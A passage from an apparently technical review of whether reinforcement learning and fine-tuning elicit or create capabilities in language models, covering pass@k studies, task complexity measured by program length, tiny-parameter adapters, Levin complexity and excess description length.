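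The main counterexample to Yue and colleagues' claim was ProRL, a recipe for much longer reinforcement learning. Its developers reported that it expands what a model can reason about. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested its models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts on each question. Of about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model and its base model both solved 2,388. The ProRL model alone solved 48, and the base model alone solved 175. Every other trained model in the comparison also lost more questions than it gained.

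Results vary considerably by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the questions at the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so the correct answers were clearly in the base model's tail. On a few other puzzles, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested, as one would expect if training had created the capability, but this evidence covers few tasks.

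Wu and colleagues also prove that ideal reweighting cannot lower pass@*k* at any *k*, which makes the crossing curves harder to explain. With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula above multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is never less than one. If pass@256 falls, training must be doing something other than what the formula describes, so the fall cannot be evidence that training only reweights in that way.

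*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall in pass@256 to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Training typically draws about eight attempts per problem. If only one succeeds, the estimated success rate is one in eight, which already makes pass@256 indistinguishable from 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it makes the model favour the solutions it happened to sample, so other solutions become rarer. In the paper's run, extending training from 5 to 20 passes over the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% on two hard benchmarks, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

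A falling average can therefore hide real gains. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while more problems dropped out of the solved set. Chance must account for some of this movement, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Their second experiment is better evidence of real gains. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, and random movement in and out of the solved set would not produce a net rise.

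*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is difficult to train a model on problems it always fails. GRPO, a popular training method, samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the reward has no effect on the weights. If the model has a 0.001 probability of success on each attempt, all eight attempts in a group of eight fail 99% of the time.

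Cai and colleagues got round this by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on structured solutions to them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Li and Liu would attribute the expansion to the new information as well as the reward. But about 60 problems is very little material for learning new mathematics, and the solutions may have prompted the models to use methods they already knew. Accessible support classifies the result as creation either way, because the criterion depends only on whether the problems were out of reach before.

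### Learning to combine known skills

When a benchmark uses real problems, it is hard to tell what the base model had already learned in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions that transform strings of text. They first taught a model individual functions, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more than two functions, although its reinforcement learning had included none that long. The ability to combine skills also transferred to a different task for which the model knew only the separate skills. Next-word training on the same data produced none of these results, and reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them.

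In their own account of the work, they argue that pass@*k* studies reached a pessimistic conclusion because the tasks were ones the base model already did well on. When the base model can solve nearly every question in 256 attempts, there is little left to gain. This criticism is fair for several of the benchmarks above, but less so for Minerva, where the base models failed many questions even with thousands of attempts.

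*Select and Improve* (2026) found a limit to this result. Its tasks chained calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts when fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but the same reinforcement learning brought no improvement when fine-tuning had covered only the separate calculations. The two findings may be compatible, because Yuan and colleagues began with simple combinations, which a model might occasionally get right, while a model that has never combined anything may fail every five-part chain and so get no signal to learn from.

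If that is correct, elicitation and creation can occur in one training run. Reward amplifies the model's rare successes on two-step problems, and the resulting habit lets the model solve longer problems that it could not solve before. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern with ordinary problems, where training on chained pairs also helped with chains of three.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining. This raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly, but only pass@1 when the models had first been fine-tuned on correct solutions to the same questions. The suggested explanation is that fine-tuning had already made the models able to produce the solutions, so reinforcement learning could only make them more frequent. Since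 32 attempts is a small number, a larger one might have shown that the gains without fine-tuning also came from solutions the models could already produce, but rarely.

More recent studies have not ended the dispute, partly because researchers draw the same conclusion from opposite results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with one billion parameters through 13 stages of training. Its pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, yet they too conclude that training only sharpened existing knowledge. The 94.5% shows that most solutions were within reach from the beginning, but by the accessible-support criterion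 the rise to 96.9% is, if anything, a small expansion.

On the whole, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' view that standard training, in models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly increased the frequency of solutions the base model could already find in a few hundred attempts. It does not support the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can never do more. The experiments on combining skills are the best evidence against that claim, because the researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand.

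### Every response has some probability

A language model calculates the probability of each next word with a function called softmax, which never returns exactly zero. Every finite text therefore has some probability, including a correct proof of a theorem nobody has proved. If a model's support is strictly defined as every text with nonzero probability, it already contains every finite text, so training cannot enlarge it and no behaviour falls in the unsupported regime.

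Li and Liu accept this, which is why they define support by what a model can produce in practice. Wu and colleagues make the definition precise by choosing a small number ε and counting a question as accessible if the model answers it correctly with probability above ε. They sum the probabilities of all correct responses because any particular long text is extremely improbable, even if the model routinely produces text of that kind.

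The same model, with the same weights, can have access to a behaviour under one sampling rule but not under another. Many experiments, including those of Yue and colleagues, discard the least likely words at each step, which gives some responses a probability of exactly zero.

### The verdict depends on the budget

A practical definition requires choosing a budget, and that choice can reverse the verdict. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL solved 28% of questions at the first attempt and its base model 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. An evaluator would therefore conclude that training had greatly extended what the model could do if the budget were one attempt, but had reduced it if the budget were 1,024.

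No finite number of failed samples can prove that a behaviour is absent. After 8,192 failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of success is still about one in 2,700.

Li and Liu reply that accessible support is relative to a base model, a sampling rule, a way of judging answers and an amount of computing, and was never meant to be a fixed property of a model. They call it a diagnostic concept with no unique method of measurement. They therefore think a claim of creation should specify the mechanism behind a gain as well as report the gain.

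The reply is reasonable for sampling. Someone assessing misuse can set the budget at the number of samples a likely attacker could draw, and can ask whether that attacker would recognise a correct answer. The reply works less well for search and training. Li and Liu include search in the budget that defines what a model can already reach, but they also list it among the ways of expanding that reach. For the ten-step proof, the criterion doesn't determine whether 100 tries with a step-by-step checker are part of the budget, in which case the proof was accessible all along, or part of the intervention, in which case the checker helped make it accessible.

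### The six cases

Li and Liu wrote about training, but the criterion also applies to prompts. One compares what the model can produce within the budget with and without the prompt.

| Case | Chance of success beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Locked skill | Low without the password | Elicitation, if the budget includes a little training |
| Phone book | 1 in 10 million per name | Creation |
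| Door code | 1 in 10,000 | Creation at 256 attempts, elicitation at 10,000 |
| Answer key | Depends on the test | Creation or elicitation, never supplying |
| Grammar book | Very low without the book | Creation, if the capability is translating Kalamang |
| Blank computer | None without a program | Creation, never supplying |

The locked skill should have been an easy case for the criterion. But if the budget covers only sampling without the password, good answers may be so rare that the password appears to create the skill. Trying passwords at random does not help, because there are far too many. The criterion classifies the skill correctly only if the budget also includes a short period of training that would unlock it. That training must be limited, or the phone book would count as accessible too.

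The criterion classifies the phone book correctly at any realistic budget of guesses. It can misclassify the door code, because researchers testing models on mathematics problems have used budgets close to the 10,000 guesses at which a lucky hit becomes likely. Requiring repeated success would correct this, since a guesser who finds the code once will still fail on most attempts.

The model presumably could not translate correctly into Kalamang without the grammar book, so adding the book to the prompt brought correct translations into the support for as long as the book stayed there. The model may already have had the more general skill of learning to translate from a book.

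The answer key and blank computer examples show that the criterion is incomplete. It correctly implies that a computer without a program cannot play chess, but it can only classify a change as elicitation or creation. If a prompt makes a correct answer accessible, the criterion classifies the change the same way whether the model worked the answer out or copied it. Telling these cases apart requires examining the content of the intervention, for instance by measuring the length of the program that someone had to add.

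## The shortest addition that makes the model succeed

A failing model can succeed when given a password, which contains almost none of the information the task requires, or an answer key, which contains nearly all of it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure this difference in bits by comparing the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help to the shortest one that does so without the model. If the first takes a few thousand bits and the second takes millions, the model must already contain most of the information the task requires.

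They developed the measure to clarify the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed by Zhou and colleagues in 2023. The hypothesis is that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and the later training that turns it into an assistant mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Zhou and colleagues' evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. Other researchers supported the hypothesis by changing only a few weights, or by using only a careful prompt.

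The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Raghavendra and colleagues, and separately Lambert, took it to imply that a model's score should stop rising after a few examples. They found scores on many tasks kept rising and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. Its defenders could reply that a few examples had still produced most of the gain. Both sides could be right, because they were using different target scores.

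### Defining the complexity of a task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task T at score *d* as the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

C(T, *d*) = the smallest length(P) such that score(P) ≥ *d*

The program must be self-contained, so any facts or data it uses count towards its length. If the program may also read the weights θ of a model, free of charge, the shortest length becomes

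C(T, *d* | θ) = the smallest length(P) such that score(P with θ) ≥ *d*

The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

I(T, *d*; θ) = C(T, *d*) − C(T, *d* | θ)

For example, a program that answers 90% of school arithmetic problems has to parse English, plan the steps and calculate. Suppose the shortest such program is ten million bits long. If the shortest program that reaches the same score by calling a particular model is 5,000 bits long, that model holds 9,995,000 bits of information about the task at that score.

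The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Task complexity covers a whole range of inputs and allows some wrong answers, which suits machine learning better. It also inherits several useful properties:

- Access to a model never makes the shortest program longer, because a program can ignore the model. The information is therefore never negative.
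- A program without access to the model could include a compressed copy of its weights. Up to a small constant, the information a model holds about any task therefore cannot exceed the length of the shortest description of its weights.
- A higher target score never has a shorter program than a lower one.
- Switching to a different programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, which is the same for every task. The constant may be thousands of bits, so the measure says little about very small tasks.

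In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks T and a reasonably high score *d*, C(T, *d*) is high but C(T, *d* | θ) is low. The first condition excludes tasks such as outputting a four-digit door code, which need only a short program even without a model.

### Prompts, examples and weights as programs

No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so researchers have to construct programs and measure them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write theirs in Python and treat the standard software libraries as part of the machine. They define a program's length as the length of its script plus any data or weights it loads, which lets them compare three very different interventions by length.

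When the addition is a prompt, the program contains the prompt's text in compressed form. The model decompresses it using the code described earlier, which gives likely text short codewords. A 50-word prompt takes 200 bits if the model gives each word a probability of one in sixteen, and more if the words are less likely.

For training examples, the program decompresses one batch with the model, trains the model on it, and then uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. If training has made the later examples more predictable, they take fewer bits. The program contains the compressed examples rather than the trained weights, because running it reproduces the training.

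For trained weights, the program contains an adapter, a relatively small set of numbers that modifies the model's own weights. Each number usually takes 16 bits, but in one method, training also determines how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them.

The measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the data or computing used to find it. Training an adapter may have required 395,000 mathematics problems, for example, but the program contains only the resulting weights.

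### How short the programs turned out to be

The experiments used three open models: SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. The tasks were GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas.

Before adaptation, the pretrained models answered between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K questions correctly. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy to 72.2%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, from 22.6 to 34.4.

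These lengths overstate how much information the programs add to the model. The script that runs an unmodified model already takes 2,952 bits, so the additions come to about 1,400 and 1,000 bits. That is too little to encode English, French or school arithmetic, so the models must already have had the capabilities needed for these scores.

Higher scores need much longer programs. Olmo3-32B's best result on GSM8K, about 78.4%, took a program of around 1.2 million bits, the size of an image file. That is about 275 times as long as the program that reached 72.2%. This explains much of the earlier disagreement. Most of the gain came from a very short addition, as defenders of the hypothesis had argued, but scores kept improving with far more data, as the critics had found.

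The comparison also shows why one kind of intervention failing is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Chen, Perin and colleagues argued in 2025 that training only a model's output layer reveals its superficial knowledge. Because this training did poorly on GSM8K, they concluded that mathematical reasoning requires more than superficial knowledge. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried it on Olmo3-7B, it produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the best alternatives. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

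The size of a change in the weights can also overstate how much information the model needs to succeed. Liu, Xiao and colleagues showed in 2024 that the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model can be compressed to about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 this would still be 3 billion bits, whereas the GSM8K training data, which someone could use to repeat the training, take up only 30 million.

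### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models with random weights, after pretraining, and after post-training (further training before release). No program they tried raised the random version of Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. Programs of similar kinds and sizes were available for both, so the difference must come from pretraining. The gap on IFEval was smaller, 26.6% against 68.5%, perhaps because gibberish can satisfy some instructions, such as avoiding commas.

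The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and one of 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved almost nothing further on either test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easier to access.

Part of the effect has a simpler explanation. The post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included the training material for GSM8K and IFEval, so the models had already been trained for both tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and plot the same curves for translation and a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but draw no separate conclusion from those two.

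A post-trained model's short programs are also uncertain evidence about pretraining, because post-training is itself an intervention. For Olmo3, it used about 45 billion tokens (short pieces of text), or 180 gigabytes. If a short prompt is then enough for success, the post-trained model has the capability, but it may have acquired it in either pretraining or post-training. For SmolLM3, post-training raised the best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. No program in the study brought the pretrained model close to 82.8%, so some of the gain may well come from what post-training taught the model.

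Before post-training, SmolLM3's GSM8K score levelled off only at a program length of 50 billion bits. The model's 3 billion parameters take up about 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, so a program this long could replace every weight with those of a different model that is good at mathematics. A bound this long is therefore no evidence of what the original model could do.

### Counting trained parameters

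Some researchers count the parameters that training adjusts. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half the gain from full fine-tuning, and training tens of thousands can recover nearly all of it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* fits this relationship with a logistic curve, an S shape that flattens as recovery nears 100%. The same pattern held across several model families, model sizes and kinds of task, including for models trained to reason at length.

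At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 1,600 bits and 10,000 take up 160,000. Choosing the parameters at random keeps the program short, because it can recreate the choice from a short seed. If training could choose which parameters to change in a model with 7 billion of them, each position would take another log2(7,000,000,000), or about 33 bits, which is about twice as much space as the value itself.

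Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further. The usual kind of adapter, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix in the model, which for a model with 8 billion parameters means training at least 3 million numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes a few random directions in which the weight matrices can move and trains only how far to move along each one. A weight matrix W becomes

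W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + ... + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W, and the matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and fixed. Training adjusts only v₁ to vᵤ, and all the weight matrices can share these values. A program can recompute everything else from the model and a random seed.

Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91% by training 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. With 120 numbers the score was 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

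Morris and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the training signal. A worked solution contains many details unrelated to its correctness, such as its exact wording, and supervised training pushes the model to store all of them. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about success. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes, the rewards in this experiment carried at most 90,000 bits. They also suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. This second explanation is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

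The size of the effect is less certain than the headline result suggests. Morris and colleagues also report a score of 88.2% on GSM8K for the same untrained model, not 76%, and 91.8% after training 13 parameters, a gain of under four points instead of fifteen. The 88.2% baseline came from an earlier study, and differences in the prompt or the grading could explain the gap between the two baselines. If so, changing how researchers present the test can raise the score nearly as much as the training does.

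Their results on harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2%. Training 196 parameters raised the average to 53.2%.

It is unclear how general this result is. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. They note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, training so few parameters would still be elicitation, but it might elicit familiarity with the test rather than a general ability to reason.

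In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested the method on ten models from four families. Training four parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, by up to 10.3 points. Training up to four parameters raised the scores of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points. This does not show that these three models lacked the skill, because the random directions may have missed it.

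Kulkarni and colleagues also found little room for improvement in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Morris and colleagues used for their main result. Even a conventional LoRA adapter added only 2.9 points, while Morris and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points on MATH-500 from full fine-tuning. Kulkarni and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, but Morris and colleagues allowed 3,072. This difference could matter a great deal if the training mainly teaches models to write longer solutions.

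Larger models seem to need smaller additions. Morris and colleagues found that, within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of the best performance. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar pattern for training examples. Fine-tuning on 29 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The same examples helped models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters only slightly or made them worse, even though their log loss on held-out solutions improved. Since the examples were the same, the larger model's gain must have depended partly on something the smaller ones lacked.

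A parameter count is still a cruder measure than program length, because it doesn't measure how much each parameter stores. Donoway and colleagues instead divide the information a model absorbs in training by the number of trained parameters. A count of 13 is informative mainly because 13 parameters of 16 bits each can store at most 208 bits.

### Only upper bounds are known

If a short program works, C(T, *d* | θ) is at most the length of that program. But a failed search doesn't prove that no short program exists, so ruling one out is as hard as ruling out a working prompt.

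Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments show how much the search method can matter. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, which tries different parameter values, builds a statistical model of the results, and uses it to choose which values to try next. Both methods adjusted the same parameters, with the same random directions and training problems. With two parameters, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by 2.2 points and Bayesian optimisation raised it by 7.1. Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, had therefore missed better programs of the same length.

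Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining examples with trained weights. The combined program stored a few batches of examples and a small set of numbers that controlled how strongly each batch affected each layer. This brought no clear improvement. They say this may mean their bounds are already tight, or only that this particular idea did not work.

The complexity without a model is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows the length of the shortest program that solves, for example, school mathematics problems in English from scratch. The information I(T, *d*; θ) is the difference between two unknown quantities, so subtracting one upper bound from another could give an estimate that is too high or too low. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore estimate only the complexity with the model, and plausibly assume that the tasks would be very complex without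 one.

This assumption is safe when the program is a thousand bits long and the task requires understanding English, but less safe when the program has millions of bits, because the program could then contain some of the capability. Prompts can also be long enough to contain the procedure for a task, a problem discussed in a later section.

### No principled threshold

A criterion for elicitation needs to specify how short the addition must be. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say there seems to be no principled way to choose a length and a score at which adaptation counts as superficial, so they report the whole curve. This is sensible for research, but an evaluator deciding whether a model already has a dangerous capability still has to choose a cutoff.

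It would help to compare the length of the addition with the complexity of the task, because 5,000 bits is a small part of a task that takes ten million bits but all of a task that takes 5,000. For most tasks of interest, though, that complexity is unknown. The limit could instead depend on what a particular user could provide. Someone with no expertise may be able to write a 1,000-bit prompt but not a million bits of expert demonstrations. But length is an imperfect guide to this too, since a short prompt may require rare knowledge and a long one may be freely available on the internet.

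### Length ignores running time

Task complexity sets no limit on how long a program may run, so a very short program can take years to produce an answer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not discuss this problem in the paper or its appendices.

For example, the rules of Go fit in a few lines of code, and computers have learned to play it better than any human by playing against themselves, without studying human games. A self-contained program could include the rules and a learning method, play against itself for as long as necessary, and then choose a move. If this program is 100,000 bits long, the complexity of playing Go at champion level is at most 100,000 bits.

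Suppose a neural network has already been through this training and has 20 million weights at 16 bits each, so it takes up 320 million bits. The information it holds about Go cannot exceed the complexity of the task, so by this measure it holds at most 100,000 bits. The measure does not count the enormous amount of computing that the network saves its owner.

Tasks with easily checked answers raise the same problem. A short program can list proofs in order of length and check each one until it finds a proof of the theorem. Given unlimited time, it will prove every theorem that has a proof, so by this measure even a strong mathematical model contains almost no information about proving theorems. Accessible support avoided this problem by limiting the search.

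The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a version of Kolmogorov complexity that charges for time as well as length. The cost of a program is

length(P) + log2(*t*)

where *t* is the number of steps it takes. Each doubling of the running time costs one more bit.

The logarithm comes from a way of searching through all programs. Suppose a computer runs every program in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. A program with *L* bits that needs *t* steps will finish after about 2^*L* × *t* steps, and the logarithm of that number is *L* + log2(*t*). Levin complexity is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time this search takes to find and run the program.

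This works well against brute force. A program could save 40 bits of length by trying all 2⁴⁰ possibilities for a 40-bit password instead of storing it. But the search takes about 2⁴⁰ steps, which adds a 40-bit penalty for running time and cancels the saving. The program that lists all proofs also gets a large penalty, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

Levin's time penalty makes much less difference for Go. If the self-play program needs 10²³ steps, the penalty is log2(10²³), or about 76 bits. A program that uses the trained network might need 10¹² steps to choose a move, which adds 40 bits. Counting time therefore adds only 36 bits to the information attributed to the network. The logarithm adds many bits for programs that search blindly, but far fewer for self-play, which learns efficiently.

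A stricter remedy is to count only programs that finish within a fixed time. If the limit is one minute per move on an ordinary computer, a program that first has to train itself no longer qualifies. A program that does qualify has to store a good player in some form, so the complexity of Go rises and the measure counts what the network contains. The disadvantage is that the result depends on the time limit, much as accessible support depends on the sampling budget.

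The problem is less serious for the tasks in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments. A self-contained translation program has to store a lot of information about French, because the meanings of French words can't be calculated. The problem is most serious for games, code-breaking, mathematical proof and other tasks that a short set of rules defines completely.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the measure when a developer considers publishing a model's weights. The developer would estimate how much information the weights contain about a dangerous task. If the amount is low, they say, publication would not make the task easier. But the amount could be low because a short program can already do the task in a million years. Publishing a model that does it in an hour would then make the task much easier in practice.

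### The six cases

We can apply the criterion to the six cases by comparing the shortest addition that makes the model succeed at the task with the shortest program that does the task without the model. If the addition is much shorter, most of the capability was already in the model.

| Case | Shortest program with the model | Shortest program without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked skill | The password, about 38 bits for eight letters | Very long | Elicitation |
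| Phone book | About 23,250 bits | About 23,250 bits | Not elicitation |
| Door code | About 13.3 bits | About 13.3 bits | Not elicitation |
| Answer key | The key | The key | Supplying |
| Grammar book | The book | The book, plus English and a way to use the book | Partly the model, partly the book |
| Blank computer | The whole program | The whole program | Supplying |

These lengths leave out the fixed cost of the script, which is similar in both columns.

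The criterion handles the locked skill better than accessible support does. The shortest program contains the password whether or not an evaluator knows the password, so the correct verdict does not depend on a training budget. An evaluator who doesn't know it will find only longer programs, such as a set of demonstrations, but these may still be far shorter than a program that writes code from scratch.

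It also resolves the door code case, as long as we compare both columns. The code takes 13.3 bits with or without the model, so the model held no information about it. In practice the measurement would be impossible, because 13 bits are too few to detect among the thousands that the script takes up.

Whether the answer key is the better program depends on how one defines the task. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so at ten bits per answer a key to all of them would take about 13,000 bits, far fewer than the 5 million that the pretrained Olmo3-7B needed to reach its best score. If the task were to answer exactly those questions, the key would be the better program, and no model would hold much information about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid this by defining the task over a distribution of questions and building their programs from separate training data.

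The criterion does not distinguish teaching a model the answers from supplying them in the prompt, because the addition contains the answers in both cases. Telling the two apart requires measuring the model again after the intervention ends. Training on the phone book reduces the remaining complexity from 23,250 bits to almost nothing, since the numbers are now in the weights, whereas the model is unchanged once the answer key is removed from the prompt.

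For the grammar book, the criterion gives an amount instead of a yes or no. The model contributes its English and its ability to apply a description of a language, and the book contributes what is specific to Kalamang. One could measure the book's share by compressing it with the model, but this could overstate it, because a shorter book might work just as well. Measuring the model's share would require knowing how long a program must be to translate Kalamang without any model, which nobody knows.

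## Information absorbed during training

Some of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured consisted of compressed training examples, which the model decompressed as it learned from them. Donoway and colleagues encode examples in the same way, but they subtract the bits the trained model would still need to encode the same number of new answers. The remainder, called excess description length (EDL), estimates how much information the model absorbed from its training data that also helps with new examples. They propose that elicitation requires little of this information and teaching requires a lot.

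### Sending the answers one at a time

Statisticians call the coding scheme prequential, short for "predictive sequential". Donoway and colleagues explain it by imagining two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the questions in a training set, but only Alice has the answers. They have agreed on every detail of the training, including the order of the examples and the random seed.

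Alice encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his copy. They each train on that example, so their models stay identical, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the second answer. If the model gives the first three correct answers probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 when Alice encodes them, she sends 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits.

By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she sent him no weights. He can also repeat any further passes she made through the training data without another message, since he now has all the answers.

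Not everything Alice sent helps with new questions. If the final model has an average loss of 0.5 bits on a held-out test, then even with that model a thousand new answers would take about 500 bits to send. EDL subtracts this amount:

EDL = Σᵢ log2(1/pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ|xᵢ)) − *n* × L_test

Here pᵢ₋₁ is the model after *i* − 1 examples, xᵢ and yᵢ are the next question and answer, *n* is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's loss on the held-out test. EDL is the area between the loss curve from the first pass through the data and a horizontal line at the final test loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) interprets a similar area as the length of a description of the final model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses such an area to estimate a related measure of information, but warns that the estimate is not rigorous.

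Suppose two models' losses both fall from 3 bits to 0.5 bits over 1,000 examples. The first model's loss reaches 0.5 bits after four examples and stays there, while the second's falls evenly throughout.

| | Fast learner | Steady learner |
|---|---|---|
| Bits Alice sends | 510 | about 1,750 |
| Bits for 1,000 new answers | 500 | 500 |
| EDL | 10 | about 1,250 |

The final models are equally good, but the second absorbed about 125 times as much information on the way.

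The two learners' EDLs also change differently as the training set grows. If training stops after *n* examples, the fast learner's EDL is still 10 bits for any *n* of four or more, so its EDL per example falls from 0.1 bits at 100 examples to 0.01 at 1,000. The steady learner's loss drops by 0.0025*n* bits over the *n* examples, and during training it is on average 0.00125*n* bits above its final value. Its EDL is therefore 0.00125*n*² bits, and its EDL per example rises from 0.125 bits at 100 examples to 1.25 at 1,000.

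Donoway and colleagues treat a curve of EDL per example that only falls as a sign of elicitation, and one that rises first as a sign of teaching. Total EDL alone can be misleading. At 100 examples, the fast learner's total is 10 bits and the steady learner's is 12.5, but the fast learner has improved by 2.5 bits per answer and the steady learner by only 0.25. A model that learns nothing has an EDL of zero, so a low total is evidence of elicitation only when the model has also improved.

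### What the theorems say

Expected EDL cannot be negative if no training step makes the model worse on average. Each example is new to the model when its loss is measured, so the expected loss on it equals the model's loss on the whole distribution of examples. Expected EDL is therefore a sum over training steps, where each term is how much higher this loss was at that step than at the end of training. No term is negative when the condition holds. The condition can fail when the learning rate is so large that training oscillates, or when training continues until the model overfits. A negative expected EDL then means that training damaged the model's performance on new examples.

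The first term of that sum is the total improvement from the original model to the final one, and under the same condition no later term is larger. The expected improvement on a new answer therefore lies between EDL/*n* and EDL. For the steady learner, this range is 1.25 to 1,250 bits, and the actual improvement was 2.5 bits. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose.

A single measurement is also noisy. The standard deviation of EDL grows in proportion to √*n* if the test set is at least comparable in size to the training set. If the loss on individual answers varies by about 1 bit, the total over 1,000 answers varies by about 32 bits, enough to hide the fast learner's 10 bits. Measuring elicitation this way therefore requires small training sets or many repeated runs.

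EDL depends on the model, the dataset and the training algorithm. With a tenth of the learning rate, the fast learner might need 40 examples instead of four. Its EDL would then be 100 bits, although the model was the same before training. Larger batches can also raise EDL, because Alice must encode a whole batch before either copy of the model learns from it. With batches of 100, a model that learns everything from the first batch still has an EDL of 250 bits. Donoway and colleagues call this dependence on the algorithm a feature, because algorithms differ in how efficiently they extract information, and they recommend keeping the algorithm fixed in any comparison. That is sensible, but the dependence rules out a universal threshold in bits.

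EDL is a practical version of an older measure, surplus description length (SDL), which Whitney and colleagues proposed in 2021. SDL subtracts *n* × L*, where L* is the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could reach. The two are related by

EDL = SDL − *n* × (L_test − L*)

so EDL is never larger than SDL, and they are equal when training finds an optimal model. Nobody usually knows L*, whereas anyone with a held-out test can measure L_test. Donoway and colleagues prove that the difference between the two measures, divided by *n*, shrinks to zero as the data grow, if the training algorithm approaches the optimum. The total difference can still grow. If the final model's distance from the optimum shrinks like 1/√*n*, for instance, the total difference grows like √*n*.

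### Random answers, many concepts and answer formats

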